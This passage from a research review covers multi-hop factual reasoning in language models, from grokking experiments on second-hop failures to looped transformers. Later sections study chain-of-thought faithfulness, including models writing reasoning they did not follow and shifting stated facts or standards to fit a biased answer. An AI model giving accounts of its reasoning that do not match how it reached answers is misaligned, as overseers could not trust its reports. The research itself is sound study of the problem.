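The copy favoured the animals that matched the new cities, although it should have given the original animals if the change contained only memorised answers. The average number of wrong answers ranked above the right one fell from 9.1 to 1.1, compared with 8.4 in a control that used a change from training on the "wug" sentences alone. The copy also somewhat favoured the original animals, so the model had memorised part of the material.

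The link between Tokyo and the tiger was invented and the models learned it late, yet they could apply it to people they had only just learned about. This favours practice over storage as the explanation. But the bridges were still real cities, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice would be enough for a bridge like Hay.

### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive experiment would independently vary when a model learns facts and how much it practices combining them, using invented people as the bridges between facts. Researchers would put half of the people into a large model's pretraining text and add the other half by fine-tuning. Within each half, some facts would also appear in combined examples. One example might use Russ's marriage as a first hop by naming the employer of Russ's spouse. If Lee works for Hay, another might use Hay's birthplace as a second hop by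 naming the city where Lee's boss was born. No text would connect Russ to Hay's birthplace. The remaining people would get the same number of extra mentions in single-fact sentences, so that familiarity alone couldn't explain a difference.

The two explanations disagree about two of the four groups:

| Invented facts | If storage matters | If practice matters |
|---|---|---|
| In pretraining from the start, never in combined examples | Model combines them | Model fails |
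| Added by fine-tuning, with combined examples | Model fails | Model combines them |

The models failed in the second group of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, which already resembles the first row, and succeeded in the "dax" experiment, which resembles the second. Both results suggest that practice matters, but one comes from very small models and the other uses familiar cities.

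The experiment would need a model that can already chain two facts. According to *Physics of Language Models*, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000 and barely produces that ability, even when the facts are in the prompt. It would be cheaper to continue training an unfinished checkpoint of an open model, such as the version of OLMo that Feng and colleagues used, with facts about the invented people mixed into its ordinary training text.

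## Why the second hop fails in models trained from scratch

Storage and practice may be two parts of one explanation, because in small transformers trained only on invented facts, practice seems to determine where a model stores a fact. If training never uses a fact as the second hop of a question, the model stores it only in its early layers. The second hop begins after those layers, too late for the model to retrieve the fact from them.

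### Memorising first, combining later

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 random facts about each entity. Each entity and relation is a single token, so a fact is three tokens, such as "Tobin, home town, Quell" (the names here stand in for numbered codes). A two-hop question consists of an entity and two relations. Given "Mara, boss, home town", an eight-layer transformer has to name the home town of Mara's boss without first naming the boss.

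The researchers trained the model on all 40,000 single facts, and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them (the practised facts). The other 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop question during training. In one main experiment, they trained it on 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact, or about 274,000 in total.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right but had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of new questions about practised facts. It had mostly memorised the answers. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

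Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting what the model has to store. To memorise everything, it must store the 40,000 facts and the 274,000 two-hop answers. To chain facts, it must store each fact in the lower layers, and again in the upper layers if the fact ever serves as a second hop, for a total of at most 80,000 items. Training also penalises large weights, which slowly favours the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, a stronger penalty made grokking happen sooner. So did more two-hop questions per fact, which add to the answers a memorising model must store. With 18 questions per fact, the model could answer 96.7% of new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding more facts while keeping the number of questions per fact the same had no such effect.

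The logit lens revealed the bridge entity at the position of the first relation even before grokking, but replacing the layer 5 hidden state at that position had little effect on the answer until the model began to generalise. Similarly, in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) could decode the bridge entity with the lens for 92% of practised facts while their model was still memorising and could not yet answer new questions.

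### Which hop has to be practised

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same kind of data and another eight-layer model, but also tests questions that mix practised and isolated facts, as Ye and colleagues had done. After 3.5 million training steps, the results were:

| Fact needed for the first hop | Fact needed for the second hop | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
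| Isolated | Practised | Above 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

The model can use an isolated fact for the first hop but not for the second, although it answers correctly when asked for either fact alone.

Ye and colleagues removed only the training questions that used certain facts as second hops. The model then failed new questions that needed those facts for the second hop, but its performance on other questions did not change, even where the same facts supplied the first hop. Practising a fact as a first hop therefore did not help the model use it as a second hop.

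### One fact's path through the layers

Suppose "Tobin's home town is Quell" is an isolated fact. When the model reads "Tobin, home town", its lower layers bring Tobin's identity to the position of "home town" and look up the answer there. By layer 5, the hidden state at that position represents Quell. Layers 6 to 8 only have to turn it into the output token, so training on this fact does not push them to store Tobin's home town.

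Now suppose that Mara's boss is Tobin, and the model reads "Mara, boss, home town". By layer 5, the state at "boss" represents Tobin, but the state at "home town" still represents only the relation. The lower layers could not look up Tobin's home town because they were still working out who the boss was. The task for layers 6 to 8 is therefore different in the two cases:

single fact: state for Quell → "Quell"

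two-hop question: state for Tobin + "home town" → "Quell"

The later layers have never had to look up Tobin's home town. The model stores that fact in earlier layers, which have already run, and it cannot go back to them.

If Tobin is also Ulla's friend, a training question about the home town of Ulla's friend would have solved the problem. To answer it without memorising the answer, layers 6 to 8 would have had to learn to get from Tobin to Quell, and they could then use that step when the question starts from Mara. The first hop doesn't need such training questions because the lower layers learn to look up every fact.

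They do need to represent Tobin in much the same way whichever fact leads to him. To test this, the researchers replaced the bridge entity's state in layer 5 with the state from a different single fact that ends in the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. For practised facts, the replacement began to work at about the time the model began to answer new questions about them. For isolated facts, it began to work later, when the model began to use them as first hops.

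Two further experiments support this account of the upper layers. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to earlier ones in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on single facts barely fell, but accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to nearly zero. Blocking it in the lower layers instead had the opposite effect.

In the other experiment, the researchers took the finished model, gave layer 6 the hidden states for an entity and a relation, such as Tobin and "home town", and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer for every isolated fact. This took less than an hour, after 263 hours of ordinary training. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the model had been failing, even though the researchers added no two-hop questions about isolated facts. This is the most convincing evidence for the explanation, because the improvement came from supplying only what they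 thought was missing.

The upper layers successfully look up the second hop for tens of thousands of practised facts. They lack the ability to look up particular facts, which is close to how Wang and colleagues had already described the problem. The paper says these layers have learned to map representations to outputs instead of reasoning over them, but that is true only of isolated facts and is too broad as a description of the layers.

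Wang and colleagues also show that a model can use isolated facts in another kind of task. They trained a similar model to compare two entities, for example to decide which of two people is younger. This also requires two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the model can look up both in its lower layers and compare them afterwards. After grokking, it did this correctly for isolated facts too. This independence between facts may also partly explain why Greenblatt found that large models add up several facts more easily than they follow a chain of the same length.

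### Longer chains

Every extra hop has to happen in a later layer, so longer chains should need deeper models. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* tests this with small GPT-2-style transformers and questions about invented people, such as who is the teacher of someone's instructor. These are the accuracies for models with different numbers of layers:

| Length of chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
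|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The model needed three layers to get above 90% on two hops, four layers for three hops and five for four hops. The paper calls these experiments preliminary, but we would expect this pattern if the model looks up one person after another.

The same study proves a lower bound on the number of layers L that a transformer needs for k hops:

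L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The questions name the relations before the person, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", so the positions that hold the relations have no information about whom the question is about. The last few positions have to collect a description of the whole chain of relations from these earlier positions. Each attention head can carry only p × d bits to each position, where p is the number of bits in each number the model computes and d is the length of a hidden state. A layer with H heads can thus carry at most p × d × H bits to each position. For some sets of relations, the number of different chains grows exponentially with the chain's length, k, so the description needs a number of bits proportional to k. A model of fixed width therefore needs more layers to carry the description as k grows.

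The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. The bound is also far too loose to explain the table. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 numbers in each hidden state and 12 heads, 8pdH is about 1.18 million if each number is 16 bits, so the bound would not require a second layer until the chain had more than a million hops. The proof shows that depth must eventually grow with the length of the chain, but the evidence that each hop needs about one layer comes from the experiments.

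Longer chains also required many more training examples. In a world of 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 questions were enough for two hops. For three hops, the model scored 5% with 100,000 questions and 95% with 200,000. For four hops, it scored 6% with one million questions and 100% with two million. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not reduce these requirements, and larger versions of GPT-2 had a similar problem in a smaller world.

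The number of possible relation sequences seems to be the main cause. With 20 relations, there are 400 sequences of two and 160,000 sequences of four. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. The researchers conclude that the number of training questions needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. The results fit that conclusion, but they cover only three chain lengths, and the researchers did not test whether fewer than 20,000 questions would have been enough for two hops. As the chains got longer, the share of all possible questions in the successful training sets fell from a half to a quarter to an eighth.

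Teaching shorter chains first greatly reduces the number of examples needed. A model that had learned from 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, for a total of 232,000 instead of two million. Mixing all the lengths from the start gave only modest gains. The order seems to matter because the model can build the lookups for early hops first and then add later ones. The number of examples needed still rose with the length of the chain.

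### Running the same layers twice

If the model stores a fact only in its lower layers, one solution is to run those layers again, as a looped transformer does. In the example, the model would work out on the first pass that Mara's boss is Tobin. On the second pass it would look up his home town using the same weights, so it would need only one copy of each fact.

Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the first four layers and the last four the same weights. Their model then learned to combine isolated facts, although much more slowly than practised ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports these accuracies for looped models:

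| First hop, second hop | GPT style, symbols | Llama style, symbols | GPT style, Wikidata text | Llama style, Wikidata text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, practised | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated, practised | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Practised, isolated | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Isolated, isolated | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

The ordinary model had answered almost no questions with an isolated second hop correctly, so these are large gains. Elsewhere, the paper reports a lower figure of 60% for a looped model on questions with two isolated facts. It also reports that a looped model with only four layers reached about 10% on such questions, while deeper ones did better.

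Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared an ordinary eight-layer model with a looped model that runs a four-layer block twice, so both do the same amount of computation. Only the looped model learned to combine isolated facts. The ordinary model could find the bridge entity but failed at the second hop.

Their looped models could also follow longer chains than they had seen in training. One that ran its layers eight times during training learned chains of up to 16 hops, and could follow chains of up to 24 when allowed more passes. The training data contained 15,000 questions for each chain length. The model learned short chains first, as in the study with GPT-2-style models, but in that study longer chains still required more training data. One looped model needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, then learned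 chains of up to 19 hops with very little further training. Longer chains may require few new examples once a model has found a procedure it can repeat.

Kohli and colleagues found that one looped model fitted its training data after roughly 100 passes through it, but took about 10,000 to learn to combine isolated facts. Running the layers too many times also makes answers worse. As the number of loops increases, the model favors the right answer more strongly up to a peak and then less strongly, and the peak is lower for longer chains.

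Looping also does not guarantee that the second pass can use the result of the first. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DiscoLoop*, with two separate groups of 500 entities. Training combined facts about the first group only, so no entity in the second group had ever served as a bridge. A looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group and 8.3% about the second. The model had only two training questions for each fact in the first group, compared with 7.2 in the earlier experiments, which may partly explain the lower scores.

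After the first pass, the model had identified the right bridge entity with a probability of almost 1, even for the second group. But the hidden state did not look much like the one the model starts with when it reads the entity's name. On a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction, the similarity was only about 0.3. The researchers then mixed the two, without any further training:

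new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × input form of the bridge entity

Setting α to 0.1 raised accuracy on the second group from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy on both groups approached 100%. The model already had the right entity and could retrieve the right fact, so the remaining problem was the form in which the first pass represented the entity. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found a similar problem in pretrained models.

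Fu and colleagues built this correction into a new design, which scored nearly 100% on both groups and about 95% on the second group when the questions were in English. The benefit outside such tests is much less certain. With 440 million parameters and training on ordinary text, the new design averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, only slightly above the 49.3 of a plain looped model. None of these benchmarks was designed to test chains of facts recalled from memory.

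### A remedy that leaves the layers alone

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, argue that an ordinary transformer can learn to combine isolated facts if training presents them differently. They kept the eight-layer design and added a second version of each isolated fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front. "Tobin, home town" becomes "placeholder, Tobin, home town", which puts "home town" in the same position as the second relation in a two-hop question. The new examples contain no combined facts.

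In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on questions with two isolated facts rose from near zero to 100% when both isolated and practised facts were in the new format. The improvement disappeared when only the isolated facts were in that format. When the researchers removed all two-hop questions from training, the model could not answer even questions about practised facts. Both kinds of fact therefore have to share the format, and the model still needs some two-hop examples to learn how to combine facts.

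The reason this works is unclear. The placeholder leaves Tobin's name in the question, so the lower layers could still find Quell early and the upper layers would have nothing new to learn. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format leads the model to process isolated facts the same way as practised ones, including at the second hop. This would fit the storage explanation if the upper layers end up with a copy of the isolated facts, but their experiments measure only the model's answers, not where the facts are stored. In the larger world that Wang and colleagues used, accuracy improved but did not reach 100% within the training time. Even so, the small-world result shows that looping is not the only way to overcome the failure.

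### What carries over to large models

Some findings about pretrained models fit this mechanism. Edits to the second hop work better in later layers, and Llama could use a newly taught fact as the first hop only if the second fact was not also new. But the strict rule does not hold for pretrained models, because the fine-tuned OLMo model that Feng and colleagues studied could use new facts as second hops without having been trained on them in that role.

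Ordinary text may give models practice at looking up facts in later layers, even if it contains no two-hop questions. When a biography mentions John Lennon and later refers to "his wife", the model has to work out whom "his" refers to before it can recall her name, so it has to look up the marriage in a later layer than if Lennon's name came immediately before. The small models never get this practice because each fact in their training data appears in one fixed form that always names the entity.

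Grokking is harder to extend to large models. The small models went through their data thousands of times and saw several two-hop questions for each fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites an estimate of only about 0.5 two-hop questions per fact for a popular set of real questions. To reach 7.2 with real facts, the paper had to use an unusually dense part of Wikidata, so even its tests on real text differ greatly from ordinary pretraining.

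The rapid growth in the number of training examples needed also can't apply to large models in its simple form. Real text uses far more than 20 relations, and most long chains of them will never appear in training, yet GPT-6 Astra got 62% of its answers right on a five-hop question. If Astra runs its layers repeatedly, the looped experiments suggest one way it could have learned this. Otherwise, training on short chains must have taught it a method that also works on longer ones, and the small ordinary transformers learned that method only in part.

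## Whether writing the steps out amounts to deriving them

In the small transformers, the second hop fails because the bridge entity arrives too late or in a form that the next lookup can't use. Writing the bridge entity down solves both problems by turning the second hop into a single-hop question.

Writing the steps out greatly improves accuracy. On the four-hop, multiple-choice questions in *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 chose the right option 49% of the time when it answered immediately and 71% of the time when it used a chain of thought.

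A model that writes out the steps doesn't necessarily derive its answer from them. It could write a wrong step and still give the right answer, or write correct steps and get its answer some other way. Researchers therefore need to know whether each written step is correct and whether the final answer depends on it.

### Grading the written hops

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) graded the written reasoning of six models by hand, keeping 1,080 answers for analysis. The models had documents to read, and the researchers counted a hop each time a model took evidence from a new document.

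One of the study's examples asks who Dambar Shah's grandchild is. One document names Krishna Shah as Dambar's son, and another names Rudra Shah as Krishna's son. A model misses a hop if it stops at Krishna, makes a wrong hop if it names the wrong son for Krishna, and adds an extra hop if it consults a document about an unrelated king. The study's seven categories combine these faults, separate early extra hops from those made after the chain is complete, and include one for misread questions.

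On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the easiest of the three question sets, most models wrote fully correct hops about 80% of the time and got nearly every answer right. This implies that close to a fifth of their answers were right despite faulty reasoning. On the harder MuSiQue questions, the larger models wrote fully correct hops only 45% to 65% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy but much less reliable hops.

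Many of these faults were extra hops, the most common problem overall. An irrelevant hop doesn't stop the others from supporting the answer. The paper's claim that right answers come almost exclusively from fully correct reasoning is less convincing, since DeepSeek-R1's results suggest otherwise. Its claim that overthinking almost always led to a wrong answer on 2WikiMultiHopQA is also hard to reconcile with nearly perfect accuracy there, since the annotators marked 19% to 41% of answers as overthinking, depending on the model.

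Long chains were much harder for small models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote every hop correctly for 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions.

A mistake in the reasoning often doesn't affect the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 cases in which a model made an error on the way to the right answer. In eight, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the answer. Only two errors undermined the argument. The cases didn't involve chains of facts, but they show why counting flawed traces doesn't tell us how many answers lack a valid derivation.

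### Where four-hop chains break

Gu and colleagues wrote their questions so they could locate the failures. One asks which political party in the *Candida* author's country of citizenship was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-member committees a group of seven people can form. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, the number is 35, and the party is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

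Each of the 967 test questions comes with four such parts and their answers. The researchers asked the parts separately and supplied the answers to earlier ones, so the results show which hops a model can perform, but not whether it wrote them correctly in its own chain. With a chain of thought, the scores were:

| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
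| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 96% | 92% | 78% | 73% |

If errors on the four parts were independent, GPT-5.4 would get all of them right on 66% of questions. Guessing among the four options on the rest would raise its score to about 75%. Its actual score of 71% is between those figures, so some of its right answers may have involved a wrong hop. The calculation is rough because errors may cluster on the same questions.

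The last part was the hardest for every model. Gu and colleagues see this as a bottleneck in combining several facts. But the last part of the *Candida* question is also harder in itself, because a model has to subtract 35 from 1968 before it can look for the party. Errors carried forward from earlier parts mattered less. Without a chain of thought, models had an average error rate on the last part of 28.3% when they had the right earlier answers and 33.0% when they had to use their own.

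Writing out the steps also can't make up for missing facts. When models got three of the four parts of a question wrong, a chain of thought made almost no difference to their accuracy on the full question. When they could answer all four parts, it raised their accuracy from about 60% to about 82%, but they still failed almost a fifth of the questions.

### Correcting a hop as the model writes

If the answer depends on the written steps, correcting a wrong step should improve the answer. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) used a separate model to check each step against the supplied documents before the main model continued. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points across three sets of multi-hop questions. When models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%.

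The improvement suggests that many answers depend on earlier hops. The test doesn't isolate that dependence, however, because the checker also advised the main model on how to fix mistakes, and the researchers had trained the checker on examples from the same question sets. Its advice may have given the main model information it lacked.

Kwon and colleagues also found that some of the questions were faulty. For 14% of the MuSiQue questions in one split, their method found no chain of supported facts leading to the official answer. A study that grades models on such questions may count a reasonable trace as flawed.

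### A wrong bridge and a right answer

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, studied chains of facts that models had to recall from memory and write out. One question asks which stock exchange lists the developer of the game *Plane Crazy*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the developer was PopCap Games, that NASDAQ listed PopCap, and that the answer was therefore NASDAQ. The answer was right, but the dataset gives the developer as InnerWorkings. The researchers had trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read entities from the model's hidden states, and it ranked InnerWorkings above PopCap Games.

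The model may have used InnerWorkings internally and written something else. It may instead have used PopCap, or guessed a well-known exchange. The example can't show which, because the model arrives at NASDAQ in each case.

Across three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the most common mismatch was that the model wrote a bridge entity that the probe didn't find internally. This happened in 32% to 54% of cases. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models took a shortcut and wrote a chain they hadn't followed.

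That interpretation is doubtful. The probe read only the position of the head entity, in the question and in the first written step. A model that writes "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber" produces his name several tokens after hers, so it must have retrieved his name somewhere, even if the probe missed it. The category also includes chains that named a wrong bridge entity.

The researchers' own intervention suggests the opposite. They took questions where further training had improved the match and replaced the hidden state for the bridge entity with one from another question. In the model whose questions they broke down by category, most of these came from this category. Even before the further training, the swap changed the output in 61% of cases. They counted any change, so the swap may sometimes have only disrupted the model, but a model that relied on a shortcut should have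 been less sensitive to it.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

A more direct test is to change a written hop and see what the model concludes. The altered hop has to lead to a different answer, unlike PopCap in the *Plane Crazy* example. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) sets out such a test for chains of facts. The entities have made-up names and the prompt lists the facts about them, so a model can't rely on facts it learned in training. The final answer can match the altered hop, stay the same or change to something else. As with swaps of hidden states, only a match is good evidence that the model used the content of that hop.

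*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this test on a 175-billion-parameter model. In one problem, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer depended on the altered step.

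On other tasks, changes made little difference. In the table, the last column is roughly the average chance that a mistake in the reasoning changed the answer:

| Task | Accuracy without writing | Accuracy with writing | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.07 |

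The LogiQA results show that an answer can depend on written reasoning even when the reasoning hardly improves accuracy. The reasoning presumably corrected some answers and made about as many correct ones wrong. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no improvement in accuracy. Later studies of filler tokens in newer models did find an improvement.

### Newer models

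Hong and colleagues used a similar test on multiplication, which has clear intermediate results. To work out 62 × 79, a model writes 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, then adds them to get 4,898. If the researchers change 558 to 561, a model that adds the written numbers will write 4,901, while one that got the product another way will still write 4,898.

Qwen3-8B followed an altered number in 66% of cases. The larger Qwen3-14B did so in 46%, although it solved more of the problems. The larger model could presumably get more of the products without using the written steps. Some answers may also have stayed unchanged because the model detected that 9 × 62 is not 561.

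Training can increase this dependence. The researchers rewarded models for answering correctly and for writing reasoning that matched what they did internally. On multiplication problems where the match improved, altering the written numbers changed the output in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards.

*NeuroFaith* (2025) finds that explanations of two-hop answers match the model's internal first hop better in larger models. This is compatible with the multiplication result, because a capable model can accurately explain how it reached an answer without needing the explanation to reach it.

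In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran the broadest test of reasoning models. They inserted flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer into the output of 12 open models, on tasks such as mathematics, code and legal decisions. They classed 49.7% of the results as unfaithful.

To count as faithful, a model had to reason consistently both with and without the insertion, and the insertion had to change its reasoning or answer. Most failures were inconsistencies, so the result doesn't mean that half of the written reasoning had no effect. Under these rules, a model that openly identified the inserted flaw and returned to its original conclusion would also count as unfaithful, although that is what a careful reasoner should do. None of the seven tasks was designed around chains of recalled facts.

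### Conclusions that come before their reasons

A model may also settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by asking models the same comparison question in both directions.

For example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro salt flat. The model wrote that the river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina, compared their hemispheres, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it gave the same locations but argued that "south" has no practical meaning for places so far apart, and incorrectly answered no. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

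Both factual hops were correct each time, so a grader who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. But the model didn't use them consistently to reach its conclusion. It changed its standard of comparison when the original one would have led to "yes".

GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of contradiction on 13.5% of the study's 4,834 pairs of questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%. A pair counted only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no for that kind of question. The rates don't measure how often a single chain of thought was written to fit its answer.

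In about half of the contradictory pairs, the models changed the facts they stated but kept the same argument. A model might give a film one release date when answering the first question and another when answering the reversed question, so that both dates lead to the same answer. An alteration test could easily miss this because it can't show why the model wrote a particular date. If the researchers changed the date, the answer might change with it, and the written step would appear to be the basis for the answer.

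Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the wording of a question affects which date the model recalls. This can't explain the roughly 18% of contradictory pairs in which the models kept the same facts and changed only the argument. The researchers could also partly read the bias from hidden states before the models began to reason. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a method that finds many more natural examples in a reasoning model.

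Arcuschin and colleagues also report "restoration errors", in which a model makes a mistake in one step and later continues from the correct version without acknowledging the mistake. In a factual chain, a model might name the wrong singer and then name the right singer's mother. The final answer would be right, but the model could not have derived it from the singer it wrote down. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies this kind of recovery by inserting errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning.

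### Questions that a model can't answer without writing

A model that can already produce an answer without writing out steps has little need to derive it, so the steps may have no effect on the answer. The same model may depend on every step when it can't answer without writing, so these results don't show that written steps generally have no effect.

If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a researcher changes its first written step to say that Dallas is in California, the model may still answer "Austin" because it can answer the question without that step. But suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a little-known chemist was born, and the model can't get from the chemist to the host country on its own. If the researcher changes the written year from 1988 to 1984, the model has little else to rely on and should answer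 "the United States".

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) supports this distinction. On easy tasks, models still gave the right answer when the written reasoning was altered, while on hard tasks they followed the altered reasoning even when it was wrong. The effect varied sevenfold between subjects within a single exam benchmark. Across 28,584 continuations, a task's difficulty for the particular model accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the analysis could explain, and the type of alteration accounted for 0.8%. Training a model specifically to reason partly offset the effect of difficulty.

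*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests why this happens. If a model starts out confident and then makes a mistake in its reasoning, going back to its first answer will often be more accurate than giving the answer that follows from the mistake.

The scores with and without writing also set a minimum for how many answers need the writing. If a model's accuracy is w with a chain of thought and i without one, then

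share of right answers that need the writing ≥ (w − i) / w

In Lanham and colleagues' study, this minimum is about 1% for ARC Easy and about 35% for AQuA. For SOCRATES it is about 91%, since GPT-4o scored 92.8% with a chain of thought and no model scored above 8.4% without one. Writing out the steps clearly helps models reach the answer on chains like these. Filler tokens have brought much smaller gains on chains of facts, so the extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

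But an answer can depend on the written steps without depending on the right ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how much answers depend on steps other than those that should support them. Such dependence was more common when models were less certain of their answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that writing out steps changed answers least when models already held strong beliefs, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak. Hard questions may therefore make models depend more on what they write without making them use it correctly.

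The year questions in SOCRATES would allow a stricter test. Researchers could change the chemist's written birth year to several other Olympic years and check whether the answer changes to the matching host each time. They could also change an irrelevant detail, such as the chemist's birthplace, which should not change the answer. If a model wrote the correct year and passed both checks, its written hops would function as a derivation.
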